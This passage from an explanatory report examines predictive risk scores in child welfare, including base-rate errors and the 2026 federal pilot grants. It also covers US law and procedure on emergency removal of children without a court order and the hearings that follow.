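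The analysis suggested that centers were applying different standards to children at similar risk. The centers' directors responded with a new policy: "If the safety of a child is in doubt, protect the child." Here, "protect" probably includes taking a child into temporary custody. If so, the rule could affect removals more than a score does, because it applies to every doubtful case, not just the families a model flags.

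The project reported that abuse recurred less often afterward. But a child in custody cannot be abused again at home, so a lower rate does not show that staff chose the right children. Judging their choices would also require knowing how many of the children the centers took into custody would have been safe at home.

### Why most warnings of rare harm are wrong

Suppose 1 child in 1,000 will suffer severe harm, and an agency runs a very good model on 100,000 children. The model flags 90 percent of the children who will be harmed and only 5 percent of those who will not.

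Of the 100 children who will be harmed, the model flags 90 and misses 10. Of the other 99,900, it flags 4,995. The agency therefore receives 5,085 warnings, of which 90 are right, or about 1 in 56. The general formula is:

share of warnings that are right = (p × s) / [(p × s) + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of all children who will be harmed, s is the share of those children whom the model flags, and f is the share of the remaining children whom it flags by mistake. With p = 0.001, s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, 1.8 percent of flagged children will be harmed. The share is low mainly because p is small. Among 100,000 children, the model correctly flags 90 of the 100 who will be harmed and mistakenly flags 4,995 of the other 99,900.

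If the agency set a stricter threshold, the model might flag half of the children who will be harmed and 0.5 percent of the rest. The agency would then receive about 550 warnings, of which 1 in 11 would be right, but the model would miss 50 children instead of 10. For 90 percent of warnings to be right while the model still found half of the children who will be harmed, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in every 18,000 of the others. Officials should therefore have been suspicious of a claim that thousands of children each had a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury before anyone acted on it.

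Los Angeles's abandoned AURA project seems to have had this problem. According to 17sog (2026), a newsletter that cites a 2017 county report, its pilot identified 171 of the highest-risk cases but also produced 3,829 false positives. If so, about 4 percent of its warnings were right. The figures are secondhand, but a proportion this low would be expected for a rare outcome.

Removal is much easier to predict in this sense because it is more common. With the same error rates, two-thirds of the invented model's warnings would be right if p were 0.1, a little below the removal rate among investigated children in Allegheny's early data. An agency can therefore report far better figures for predicting removal than for predicting severe harm, even though it most wants to prevent severe harm.

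How much a low success rate matters depends on what a warning triggers, so a model accurate enough to set the order of file reviews can be far too inaccurate to justify removing a child. If each of the 5,085 warnings led to an hour of file review, the agency would need about two and a half full-time reviewers, and 90 of the children whose files they read would be in serious danger. That could be a good use of money if the reviews helped. If each warning led to a home visit, investigators would visit thousands of families in which no severe harm was coming, though some might need other help. If each led to a removal, the agency would separate 4,995 children who were not in serious danger from their parents to reach the 90 who were.

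These programs are also hard to evaluate because, when maltreatment is uncommon, a program has to serve many families before researchers can detect any effect. A pilot in a few offices may be too small to show whether it prevents deaths. *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) discusses the difficulty of evaluating Hello Baby, an Allegheny program that offers support to families with new babies.

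### The federal grants of 2026

On May 28, 2026, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that oversees child welfare funding, offered $6 million in grants for more state, territorial and tribal agencies to try such tools (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). An executive order by President Trump, "Fostering the Future for American Children and Families", directs ACF to expand states' use of technology, including predictive analytics.

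The announcement connects prediction with removal more openly than Allegheny does. ACF hopes the tools will keep low-risk families out of the system and so reduce unnecessary entries into foster care. It also hopes flagging high-risk cases will ensure that "children who truly need placement receive it quickly". Under the second aim, staff would use a prediction to speed up the decision to place a child. A quicker placement helps a child in immediate danger, but it leaves less time to discover that a warning was wrong.

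The formal notice, Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), offers ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 for three-year projects. ACF is interested in uses at several steps:

- At the hotline, models could help staff make more accurate and consistent decisions about reports.
- During investigations, they could flag high-risk cases and produce risk scores for reviewers who check the work.
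- Before any removal, they could identify "candidates for foster care". Despite the name, these are children who may be able to stay at home if the family receives federally funded prevention services.
- After a removal, they could help agencies find and keep foster homes and match children with suitable families.
- Managers could use them to distribute work among staff.

A wrong prediction does different harm at each of these steps. A false warning during an investigation might cause a child to be removed from home, while a poor match with a foster family can mean another move for a child who has already been removed.

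The notice requires human involvement but specifies little about it. Applicants must explain how staff will use predictions with "professional judgment and oversight". They must also plan to recalibrate the model, test whether its risk thresholds suit local conditions, and provide opportunities for "clinical overrides", in which staff depart from the result. Federal officials must approve each project's plans before the agency carries them out, but this approval doesn't cover decisions about individual children. The project requirements let the agency decide who may override a score, whether staff must reach a view before they see it, and whether parents can learn the score.

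ACF cites high staff turnover and large caseloads as reasons to supplement professional judgment with a model. But new or hurried staff may also be less likely to question a score, which would weaken human oversight. Linda Spears of the Child Welfare League of America says in Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* that a tool "will not fix all of the things that contribute to poor decisionmaking".

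The rules on bias are also hard to apply. Under the notice, applicants are asked to show experience in reducing bias but may not spend the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion. An agency could reasonably wonder whether it may use the grant to test its model for racial gaps, the kind of test that produced much of what is known about Allegheny's tool. ACF should answer that question before the models go into use.

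In August 2026, ACF chose Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation to test predictive analytics in child welfare. Each will receive about $600,000, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. The projects were due to begin on September 30. Alex Adams, who heads ACF, said all the projects focus on "decision support, not decision making".

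That phrase could describe every tool in this section, including the one in Illinois, so readers can't tell from it how close a project is to removal. Some recipients will sort hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements, finding children permanent homes or reducing paperwork, but ACF hasn't said publicly which of the ten will do what. Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026) promises faster, better-informed decisions about what families need and how to keep children safe. Those aims could fit a tool at almost any step, and the announcement does not mention matching children with foster homes.

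There may be other new projects besides the ten. Adams told StateScoop that any state can ask the federal government to pay half of certain costs of building a predictive model, without waiting for another round of grants.

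## Removing a child before a judge has ruled

A risk score can help prompt an investigation of a family, but removing the child requires a separate legal basis, normally a parent's consent or a judge's order. In an emergency, the agency or the police can remove a child without prior outside approval, so the definition of an emergency is very important.

### Why a judge normally comes first

The Constitution limits when a state can remove a child before a judge has ruled. The Supreme Court has long held that the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from depriving people of liberty without due process, protects parents' right to raise their children. In *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972), it ruled that Illinois could not take an unmarried father's children after their mother's death without a hearing on whether he was a fit parent. Federal appeals courts also treat a removal as a seizure under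 the Fourth Amendment (Brennan, 2020, *Emergency Removals Without a Court Order*). A wrongful removal can therefore violate both the parents' right to a hearing and the child's right to be free from unreasonable seizure.

Courts agree that officials can remove a child without an order when the child is in immediate danger. New York's highest court considered what that means in *Nicholson v Scoppetta* (Kaye, 2004). A federal judge had found that New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) routinely removed children from mothers because the children had been exposed to a partner's violence against the mother. The state court held that such exposure does not by itself make a child neglected, and that an agency can't presume it justifies removal. The danger must be "near or impending, not merely possible." An agency therefore needs evidence about the particular child, even if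 many children in similar homes come to harm.

The court also described four legal routes to removal, in order of urgency. An agency can obtain the parent's written consent. Without consent, it should file its case and ask for a hearing. If there is no time for a hearing, it can ask a judge for an order before filing. It may remove the child without an order only if there is no time to ask for one.

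### Where the federal courts disagree

According to *Challenging the Removal of Children* (Shapiro, 2015), the Supreme Court has never decided whether an agency may remove a child for protection without a court order, and the federal appeals courts disagree.

In the Second Circuit, which covers New York, there is no emergency if officials have reasonably sufficient time to reach a judge. The leading case is *Tenenbaum v. Williams* (1999). A caseworker took a girl out of her kindergarten class at midday on a Tuesday so that doctors could examine her for signs of sexual abuse. The agency had known about the allegation for several business days and did not explain why it had not sought a court order.

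The Ninth and Tenth Circuits take a similar view. In *Roska v. Peterson* (2003), the Tenth Circuit found no emergency when Utah officials removed a 12-year-old boy because they suspected that his mother was causing or inventing his illnesses. Doctors had suspected this for some time, his condition that day was not unusual, and his own doctor advised against removing him. In *Rogers v. County of San Joaquin* (2007), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the children faced long-term harm if their parents did not change. But officials could have obtained a court order in a few hours, and nothing suggested that the children would come to serious harm in that time.

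The First and Eleventh Circuits give caseworkers more freedom. In *Doe v. Kearney* (2003), the Eleventh Circuit rejected the Second Circuit's focus on whether there was time to get a court order. It held that a caseworker needs reasonable cause to believe a child is in imminent danger, and that courts should weigh all the circumstances. The Florida caseworker in that case had interviewed the family and consulted her supervisor and the agency's lawyers before removing the children. The judges took these steps as a sign of care, but they also suggest that there might have been time to contact a judge.

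In *Tower v. Leslie-Brown* (2003), the First Circuit accepted removal based on a reasonable suspicion that abuse had already happened or was imminently threatened, as long as a prompt hearing followed. Brennan objects that this loose standard nearly abolishes the right to a hearing before removal. The best defense of the standard is that a caseworker facing a frightened child shouldn't have to worry that a court will later say she could have waited another hour. That defense is much weaker when the delay was a day or more.

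Allegheny County is in the Third Circuit, where the leading decision is *Croft v. Westmoreland County Children and Youth Services* (1997). In that case, a caseworker relied on an anonymous, secondhand allegation when she told a father to leave home or she would place his daughter in foster care. The court required evidence supporting a reasonable suspicion that the child had been abused or was in imminent danger of abuse, and it found the evidence insufficient. That wording is closer to the First Circuit's standard than to the Second Circuit's.

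The Second Circuit's *K.W. v. The City of New York et al*, decided on May 19, 2026, shows how an agency can rely on family history instead of an emergency to remove a child. ACS took a newborn boy from his father without a court order. According to the Daily Record's *Second Circuit* (2026), the agency said it was concerned that the mother had abused or neglected her other children, who had different fathers. NCCPR reports that the boy had been with his father for six days, during which the agency never asked a court for permission. Nobody had accused the father of harming him, and father and son were separated for nearly three years.

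The appeals court allowed the suit to continue, but the father has not yet won. According to the Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2026), the case depends on whether officials had reasonably sufficient time to get a court order. The mother's history could have been a reason to ask a judge for one, but it doesn't explain why ACS could not ask during those six days.

### Who can act without an order

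State laws also differ on who may take the child and on how urgent the danger must be. According to Shapiro, Oregon's law in 2014 required only that a child's condition or surroundings reasonably appeared to jeopardize the child's welfare. New York, Texas, Arizona and Pennsylvania require a more urgent danger.

| State | Who can remove a child without an order | Does the statute require that there be no time for one? |
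|---|---|---|
| New York | Police and designated agency staff | Yes |
| Texas | Agency staff, with two managers' approval, and police | Yes |
| Arizona | Agency staff and police | Yes, since July 2018 |
| Pennsylvania | Police and authorized court officers; doctors and hospital heads can hold a child briefly | Not explicitly |

Section 1024 of New York's Family Court Act (New York State Senate, *Emergency removal without court order*) lets an official remove a child before a judge has ruled if two conditions are met. The official must have reasonable cause to believe that staying at home puts the child's life or health in imminent danger, and there must be too little time to apply for an order. The second condition should be hard to meet on a working day, because *N.Y. Fam. Ct. Act § 1022* requires the court to schedule such an application for the same day.

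The official must give the parents written notice of their right to a lawyer and to ask the court for the child's return. The New York State Senate's *Action by the appropriate person designated by the court* requires the agency, except in abuse cases, to send the child home if it concludes there is no imminent risk. The agency can therefore correct its own mistake without a judge's ruling, but only if it recognizes the mistake.

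Texas relies more on managers. The Texas DFPS's *Basic Process for Conducting an Emergency Removal before Obtaining a Court Order* requires approval from the caseworker's supervisor and a program director, who may also ask the agency's lawyer to approve the removal. By the next business day, the caseworker must ask the lawyer to file the case and request an emergency hearing. The caseworker's sworn statement must include any critical family history, such as evidence that someone in the household has seriously injured or sexually abused a child, which is far more specific than a risk score.

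The alternative in Texas is an order that a judge issues without hearing from the parents. Under the Texas DFPS's *Basic Process for Obtaining a Court Order before Conducting an Emergency Removal*, the caseworker has up to 24 hours after the program director's approval, or until the next business day, to give the lawyer the papers. The judge can refuse the order before anyone takes the child.

Pennsylvania gives the power to fewer officials. Its Juvenile Act (42 Pa.C.S. § 6324) allows a police officer or an authorized officer of the court to take a child if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the child is ill, injured or in imminent danger from the surroundings, and that removal is necessary. Under the Child Protective Services Law (23 Pa.C.S. § 6315), a doctor treating the child, or a hospital's director or written designee, can also take the child into protective custody if immediately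 necessary. They can't hold the child for more than 24 hours unless the county agency gets a court order, and a judge must be available day and night to rule on those requests.

Neither law lists county caseworkers, so an Allegheny caseworker who finds a child in danger and has no court authorization to act must ask for an order or call the police, as the caseworker did for the hungry girl and her baby brother. In both the Hackney and Scholl cases, county staff applied for emergency authority before officials took the child.

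Emergency removals can be common even where only police can make them. Minnesota's child protection agencies can't remove a child without a parent's consent, yet *Child Protection Removals and Reunifications*, a state audit, found that more than half of placements outside the home begin with an emergency hold by police. The Marshall Project's *The Hidden Trauma of Short Stays in Foster Care* (2020) found that very short stays in care seemed most common in high-poverty areas where only the police could remove children without a court order. An officer called to a home at night may know little about the family or which relatives could help.

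### Arizona's reform

Arizona changed its law to involve a judge earlier. Until mid-2018, its child protection agency could remove a child without a court order if it had probable cause to believe that the child was, or soon would be, a victim of abuse or neglect, even if there was time to ask a judge first.

Getting an order was also slow. The Arizona Department of Child Safety's *Court Authorized Removal Report* (2018) explains that a caseworker had to file a full court case at the same time, with help from the state's lawyers, which stretched the process to several days. The juvenile courts were closed in the evenings, on weekends and on state holidays.

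The new system, which courts planned to start on July 1, 2018, lets a caseworker anywhere in the state submit a request online at any hour. The caseworker explains why each child needs to leave home. A judge in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, can contact the caseworker with questions before ruling on each child separately. The agency expected about 1,700 staff to need access.

The courts budgeted about $316,000 a year for one and a half court commissioners and a clerk. Arizona had removed 5,236 children in one six-month period before the change, according to a news story reposted by the blog What Every Parent Should Know About CPS (2018). At that rate, the extra court staff would cost about $30 per removed child.

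Arizona law still has an exception for emergencies. An emergency now requires probable cause to believe that a child is likely to suffer serious harm before a judge could issue an order. In addition, either there must be no less intrusive alternative or the case must meet another condition in the statute. Some people in the field predicted in 2018 that this exception would leave the reform with little effect.

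Greg McKay, the agency's director at the time, said in the Arizona Department of Child Safety's *Department of Child Safety xplores changes to child removals* (2017) that involving a judge earlier would protect caseworkers as well as citizens. The agency's leaders did not present the change as a way to reduce removals, and staff were promised in a memo that the state would stay "committed to an aggressive approach to keeping children safe."

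The agency later objected to reports that investigators had previously decided on removals by themselves. In its *Statement from DCS regarding removal of children*, it said that supervisors had always had to review and approve removals. Its examples of emergencies were parents who had died, been jailed or been hospitalized after a crash, and children whom nobody was available to care for. Those are easy cases because no parent is there. The agency's treatment of parents who are present and want to keep their children is a harder and more important test.

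No published before-and-after study seems to isolate the effect of Arizona's reform. Counting removals would not be enough, because parents can agree under pressure to send a child to relatives, and Arizona does not count those moves as removals. A useful study would also report how often judges refused removal requests, how long they took to rule, and whether any child suffered serious harm while a request was pending.

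### Whether the exception has become routine

Brennan argues that emergency removal has become routine. She blames vague laws that let caseworkers decide what counts as an emergency, and proposes that Congress make the narrow emergency exception a condition of federal child welfare funding.

She also cites 2018 testimony to the New York City Council by Lauren Shapiro, a Brooklyn lawyer who represents parents. Shapiro said that family court judges commonly postpone a removal request until the next day and remind everyone that ACS has emergency powers. If so, some emergency removals happen after the agency has done what the law requires and the judge has postponed the decision, a problem that better training for caseworkers would not solve.

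In New York City, 34 percent of nearly 4,000 removals in 2014 took place without a court order, and the share rose in each of the next three years, according to WNYC's *Family Separations in Our Midst*. The Legal Aid Society's *Archer v. NYC As Filed Complaint* (2026), from a class action against the city, puts the share at around half in recent years and counts 1,397 children in 2025.

But the number of emergency removals in 2025, about 1,350 children (34 percent of nearly 4,000), was close to the number in 2014. Much of the rise in their share comes from a fall in removals with a court order. ACS could argue that true emergencies stayed constant while it found ways to avoid other removals. The yearly figures make that less convincing, because emergency removals rose between 2014 and 2017 before falling again. The plaintiffs also point out that judges decline to keep many of these children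 in custody at the first hearing.

An ACS spokesperson says in *NYC illegally took newborn from father* that the agency considers emergency removal only after "all other options have been ruled out."

New York City's experience also suggests that a stricter written rule can have a limited effect. In 2011, after lawyers for parents threatened to sue, ACS issued a protocol allowing removal without a court order only if the child would probably come to immediate harm while staff sought one. Shapiro says this helped reduce emergency removals, but she gives no figures, and WNYC's figures show that these removals were rising again within a few years.

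National figures are harder to interpret because the word "emergency" covers different procedures. *The Imprint, Analysis of Emergency Removals*, a summary of a news investigation by a national judges' council (NCJFCJ), says most children enter foster care through emergency removals before their parents get a hearing. Those removals can include cases in which a judge signed an order after hearing only from the agency. According to NCCPR, Emory University researchers examined 90 removal requests in Georgia, all of which were classed as emergencies and handled without the parents present. A judge was involved in those cases, unlike in many of the New York removals, but a judge who hears only one side is a weaker check than a full hearing.

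The agencies' strongest argument is that a child can die while officials wait. Child Welfare Monitor's *How did peer reviewers let this one get by?* cites a newspaper editorial that linked a 35 percent drop in Washington State's petitions for foster care since 2021 to a 67 percent rise in child deaths and near-deaths between 2020 and 2024. The blog says no good data has supported or refuted such fears, and it criticizes a new study that claims to refute them.

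The Washington figures concern children who stayed at home for months or years, whereas Arizona's portal is meant to produce a decision quickly. Even if fewer removals led to more deaths in Washington, that would not settle how long an agency should wait for a judge. The plaintiffs in New York also infer too much from a fall in removals, though they reach the opposite conclusion. They note that removals fell during the pandemic without a visible rise in harm, but teachers and doctors were seeing fewer children then, so abuse was easier to miss.

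### A family that scores 20

Even the highest risk score would not by itself meet the test for emergency removal. In an invented case, a two-year-old boy in Allegheny County lives with his mother, and the household scores 20, the maximum. The agency removed his older sister four years ago, and his mother has a jail record. A caseworker visits and finds the boy well fed, uninjured and playing on the floor. His mother is sober. Nothing in the home suggests immediate danger, so there is no basis for an emergency removal.

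The score predicts removal over two years, much longer than the hours an emergency lasts. At a score of 20, the Colorado tool's 48 percent chance of removal is about 1 in 1,100 on any one day if the risk is spread evenly over the 730 days. The risk is probably higher soon after a report, but even ten times that daily rate would be about 1 in 110. The chance that officials will remove the boy is also a poor reason to remove him now.

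Now suppose the caseworker finds the mother unconscious beside a syringe within the boy's reach. No other adult is home, and nobody can contact a relative. A police officer could take him under any of the tests described here, even if the household had scored 3. But if his grandmother could arrive in ten minutes and stay with him, removal might be unnecessary.

The federal courts could disagree about a third version. The mother's former partner, who broke the boy's arm last year, leaves jail at noon on Friday. He has told her he is coming home, and she says she will let him in. On Thursday afternoon, the danger is serious but 22 hours away, which is enough time to reach a judge. In the Second Circuit, the caseworker would have to try to reach one. The judge might leave the boy with his mother and order the man to stay away. Under the Eleventh Circuit's approach, the caseworker might be able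 to remove the boy that afternoon without first going to a judge.

The risk score adds nothing useful to a request for a court order. If an assault is one reason a family scores 20, the caseworker should tell the judge about the assault. The judge can ask who did it and when, and the mother can dispute it later.

### What the file should show

A reviewer should start by listing, in order, when the agency learned of the danger, when it expected harm to occur, when it tried to reach a judge and when it took the child.

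Two New York cases show why the time of a removal matters. In *Matter of Lucinda R. (Tabitha L.)*, ACS took children into custody at 3:30 a.m. after someone found them wandering the streets and staff could not find the parents. In *Matter of David G. (Blossom B.)*, the agency took a boy without an order although the parties had been in court all that day and were there all the next day. To justify that removal, the file would need to describe a danger that arose after court closed and could not wait until morning.

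A long gap between learning of a danger and acting on it needs an explanation, such as a new injury or a relative who withdrew an offer to help. The file should also record each attempt to reach a judge, because otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether the judge was unavailable or nobody called. Part of this is easy to check in Arizona, where *Ariz. R. P. Juv. Ct. 327* requires a judge who approves an order orally to record the date and time.

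The file should also explain why the agency could not keep the child safe at home. ACS's *Removal Flowchart* (2009), a training handout, tells caseworkers to consider services, other living arrangements, and getting the dangerous person out of the home. A ticked box for "no alternatives" is not enough, so a reviewer should expect to find the names of the relatives staff called, what staff offered the parents, and why each option failed.

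The description of the danger should identify what would have happened to the child and how soon. Phrases such as "high risk" or "extensive history" suggest that the caseworker relied on the family's past. If the score appears in the explanation, Allegheny's rule against showing it to investigators has also failed.

Finally, a reviewer should look at when an agency's removals without a court order take place, across many cases. A court that sits 40 hours a week is open about a quarter of the time. More than a quarter of genuine emergencies may come to light during those hours, because investigators also work mainly during the day. But if most of these removals happen on weekday mornings, the agency should have to explain why it could not reach a judge.

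## The hearing after removal

Pennsylvania calls the first hearing after an emergency removal a shelter care hearing, Minnesota calls it an emergency removal hearing, and Kentucky calls it a temporary removal hearing. This hearing is usually the parents' first chance to respond to the agency in front of someone who can send the child home against the agency's wishes.

### From the removal to the judge's order

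Suppose that, in the invented case, the officer took the hungry girl and her baby brother into custody at 7 p.m. on Tuesday. Under Justia's *Pennsylvania Code*, the officer must immediately tell their mother why they were taken and, unless a court forbids it, where they are. The officer can tell her orally but must also put it in writing within 24 hours.

The county also has 24 hours to file a written application to keep the children. The application must state the facts, what the agency did to avoid placing the children, and why nothing less drastic would work (Pennsylvania Courts, 2024). Whoever signs it can face penalties for false statements.

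Notice of the hearing can be oral because time is short. Pennsylvania Courts (2025) list the people who must receive it, including the child, the parents, their lawyers and any relative or friend who might take the child in. The mother must also be told immediately after the removal that she has a right to a lawyer, and the court appoints one if she can't afford it. The children get a guardian ad litem, who argues for their best interests.

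The hearing takes place on Friday at 9 a.m., 62 hours after the removal. The *Pennsylvania Dependency Benchbook* (2019), a manual for the state's judges from the Office of Children and Families in the Courts, explains that either a judge or a hearing officer (a lawyer whom the court appoints to hear such cases) can run it. The caseworker testifies under oath, and the mother or her lawyer can question the caseworker. The mother can also testify and call witnesses. If she says that a neighbor had promised to watch the children and left early, the neighbor can confirm it.

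The hearing can go ahead without the mother. If nobody told her about it and she swears to that, she can get a new hearing within 72 hours. The parties can agree on facts or on a plan, but they can't waive the hearing.

At the end of the hearing, the judge issues a written order. It either returns the children, perhaps with conditions, or leaves them in the agency's custody and specifies where they will live and when their mother can visit. If custody continues, the county has 48 hours to file a petition, the document that formally opens the case. The fuller hearing on whether the allegations are true should follow within 10 days.

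### How long a child can wait

Pennsylvania's 72-hour limit for holding the hearing begins when the officer takes the child. The statute, as published in FindLaw's *Informal hearing*, has no exception for weekends or holidays. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Emergency Removal Hearing* also sets a 72-hour limit, but excludes Saturdays, Sundays and holidays. Kentucky excludes the same days. Its 72 hours begin when a judge issues an emergency custody order, which may be later than the removal, according to the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *Temporary Removal Hearing*.

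Minnesota's statute sets a limit of 72 hours for the hearing, not counting weekends and public holidays. Suppose the police take a child at 5 p.m. on a Friday and the following Monday is a public holiday. Seven hours count on Friday, 48 count on Tuesday and Wednesday, and the remaining 17 run out at 5 p.m. on Thursday. The child can therefore wait six days, or 144 hours, for a hearing.

| State | Time limit | Latest hearing for this child | Longest wait |
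|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 72 hours from the removal | 5 p.m. Monday, or Tuesday if the deadline moves | 72 hours, or up to 96 |
| Minnesota | 72 hours, without weekends and holidays | 5 p.m. Thursday | 144 hours |
| Kentucky | 72 hours from the emergency order, without weekends and holidays | 5 p.m. Thursday, if the judge issued the order at the time of the removal | 144 hours |
| Oregon | 24 hours, without weekends and holidays | 5 p.m. Tuesday | 96 hours |

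Pennsylvania's deadline would fall on the holiday. The state's general rules for counting time determine whether it moves to Tuesday. *Shelter Hearings* (2020), an Oregon Judicial Department training course for judges, gives Oregon's limit.

The Minnesota and Kentucky waits are equally long, but the Kentucky child has more protection because a judge has already considered the agency's side and issued an order. In Minnesota, police can take a child on their own authority, so a hearing six days later may be the first time a judge considers the case. Kentucky parents can waive the hearing, though, and a parent who hasn't yet spoken to a lawyer might do so without realizing what she is giving up.

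These are maximum waits, and agencies can return a child sooner. The National Council of Juvenile and Family Court Judges says most states require a hearing within one to three working days, but holidays can lengthen the wait. In the case *In re O.P.* (Maryland Court of Appeals, 2020), a county agency placed a baby in emergency care on Friday, December 21, 2018. Maryland requires a hearing on the next day the court sits, which was Wednesday, December 26.

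### What the judge has to find

A Pennsylvania judge must decide whether enough facts support the agency's application and whether staying at home would be contrary to the child's welfare. The judge must also decide whether the agency made reasonable efforts to avoid the removal, or had a good reason for making none in an emergency. Finally, the judge must make findings on the search for relatives and on whether the proposed placement is the least restrictive one that meets the child's needs.

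The standard of proof is low. In Kentucky the judge needs only "reasonable grounds" to believe that the child would be abused, neglected or without proper care at home. The Idaho Supreme Court's *Shelter Care Hearing* calls the standard "reasonable cause", and Minnesota judges need "reason to believe" that going home would immediately endanger the child. Maryland requires reasonable grounds to keep a child for up to 30 days. To keep the child longer, the agency must prove its allegations by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they are more likely true than not.

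The standard of proof can decide a case. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a father caused a baby's injury. Under the preponderance standard, the agency has not proved its allegation. Under a reasonable-grounds standard, the same judge might keep the baby in care until the next hearing. Courts don't put a percentage on "reasonable grounds", so two careful judges could disagree about whether 40 percent is enough.

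The rules on evidence are loose too. In Pennsylvania the judge can rely on anything helpful, including written reports and hearsay, such as a caseworker's account of what a neighbor told her. Idaho, Maryland and Oregon also set aside the usual rules of evidence. This is reasonable because the doctor or teacher who saw the injury may not be able to come to court in two days. But an investigator's misunderstanding can then reach the judge in a written report before the parents have had time to find the person who could correct it.

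A low standard does less harm if the decision it supports expires quickly. Pennsylvania expects the fuller hearing within 10 days and Maryland within 30. In Minnesota, any party can ask for one within 60 days of the first hearing, and a judge can extend that to 90 for good cause. Minnesota partly makes up for the longer wait with a stricter duty to send children home. If services could make the home safe, the judge must generally return the child and order those services. The judge can't keep the child in foster care without explicit findings about that child.

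Federal money depends on some of these findings. According to the Pennsylvania manual, the first order removing a child must include a finding that staying at home is contrary to the child's welfare. If the finding is missing, the county can't claim federal reimbursement for any of that stay in care. Within 60 days of the removal, a court must also find that the agency made reasonable efforts to prevent it. Congress added the reasonable-efforts condition to discourage unnecessary placements.

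Under the condition on the first order, the county loses money if the finding is missing, but not if it is mistaken. This gives the agency a strong reason to get the right words into the order. The manual supplies the sentence "It is contrary to the welfare of the child to remain in the home," which a judge can copy into any order. If a judge signs an emergency order on the night of the removal, the finding belongs in that order, so the judge makes it before the parents have said anything.

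### Why the hearing can come after the removal

Courts decide when a hearing can come after the removal by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case about when the government could stop paying a man's disability benefits. The test weighs three things:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much an added safeguard would reduce that risk;
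3. the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the added safeguard.

In a removal, the first factor favors a hearing beforehand because parents and children both have a powerful interest in staying together. The second does too, because a caseworker or officer who decides in a hurry can easily be wrong. The third can outweigh both if the child might die before a judge can hear the case. Courts therefore let officials act first in an emergency, provided a prompt review follows.

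In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), a case about a suspended bank officer, the Supreme Court slightly changed the test for deciding how soon the review must follow. Courts now ask how much harm the delay causes, what reason the government has for it, and how likely it is that the original decision was wrong.

In *Jordan v. Jackson*, Luttig (1994) applied both versions for the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. According to the family's complaint, ten-year-old Christopher Jordan looked after himself for about an hour and a half after school. Someone reported this to the county on a Thursday, adding that he fought with other children at the bus stop. On Friday afternoon a caseworker who had not contacted his parents approached him on his way home. He ran and tried to hide, and she took him to foster care. She left a handwritten note on the door about half an hour before his father was due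 home. The parents thought someone had kidnapped him. The county would not let them speak to him until Monday, when it sent him home.

The court held that Virginia could keep a child for about 65 hours over a weekend without a judge reviewing the removal. It reasoned that state law allowed removal only when a child faced imminent and severe harm, so mistakes should be rare. It also accepted the state's wish to leave these decisions to specialist judges, who might not be available on a weekend. Twenty-nine other states allowed a similar wait at the time. But the court described the delay as "near, if not at, the outer limit". It also revived the family's separate claim that the county's policies had caused an unjustified removal.

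The argument about rare mistakes is weak because a strict law prevents wrongful removals only if caseworkers follow it. The Jordans sued because, by their account, a caseworker had not followed it.

The argument about weekends is better. Suppose an agency removes 100 children on Friday afternoons in a year, 10 of whom were safe at home. A judge who reviewed every case on Saturday and identified all 10 would spare each of them two nights away from home. But a judge with little information on a Saturday might also send home a child who was in danger. Luttig concluded only that the Constitution did not require weekend review. He thought it might well be wise policy and did not find its cost an especially strong objection, and the low cost of Arizona's later round-the-clock system supports him.

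In another case, a federal appeals court allowed a much longer delay. According to annotations from the Hawaii State Legislature, a caseworker took seven days to file a petition after removing several children, which broke the state law then in force. The court still held that neither the late filing nor the seven-day wait for a judge's review violated the parents' federal right to due process.

Parents who miss several days with their child may therefore do better under a state deadline than under the Constitution. The wait in Minnesota can reach 144 hours, more than twice the delay that troubled the court in *Jordan*, although that ruling doesn't bind Minnesota. Luttig also acknowledged that a faster review can only shorten a wrongful removal, not undo it. The test counts harm to the child from a few days away as part of the private interest, though how great that harm can be is a separate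 question.

### Whether judges really review the removal

Courts' own manuals and training materials describe conditions that make a thorough review difficult. The Pennsylvania manual calls this hearing the most important in the case, but it also says that clerks often add the hearing to a full schedule, so the judge has little time to prepare and witnesses may be missing.

Parents may also have no lawyer at the first hearing. The 2019 manual acknowledges that this can happen in an emergency. Office of Children and Families in the Courts' *Adjudication Hearing* (2025), a chapter from the newer edition, still says that often "counsel may not have been provided" by then. Slides from the Oregon Judicial Department tell lawyers to meet their clients before the hearing "if possible", and note that this can be difficult. A lawyer who meets a mother in the corridor can explain what is about to happen,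 but will hardly have time to find a neighbor or grandmother who might change the result.

The Oregon materials also describe clerks starting to draft the judge's order before the hearing. That is harmless if they fill in only names and dates. But if the draft already contains the finding that the child can't go home, the parents have to persuade the judge to change a finding that was written before they spoke.

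The Maryland baby's case shows that a court reviewing a removal can disagree with the agency. O.P. was born seven weeks early and spent his first seven weeks in intensive care. Three weeks after he went home, doctors found serious bleeding around his brain that they considered consistent with abuse. The evidence conflicted on whether the injury had happened at home or in the hospital. On December 26 a magistrate, a court officer below a judge, left him in the agency's care. His mother asked a judge to review the decision, and the next day the judge ordered his return. An appeals court paused that order. In January the agency prevailed at another magistrate's hearing, but the judge heard from both parents and again refused to keep the baby in the agency's care.

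O.P. went home on January 10, nearly three weeks after the removal, and by April the agency reported that he was doing well. His parents agreed to supervision, and the court recorded a finding of neglect. Maryland's highest court later ruled that the judge had applied too demanding a standard of proof, though it did not decide whether the baby should have stayed in care.

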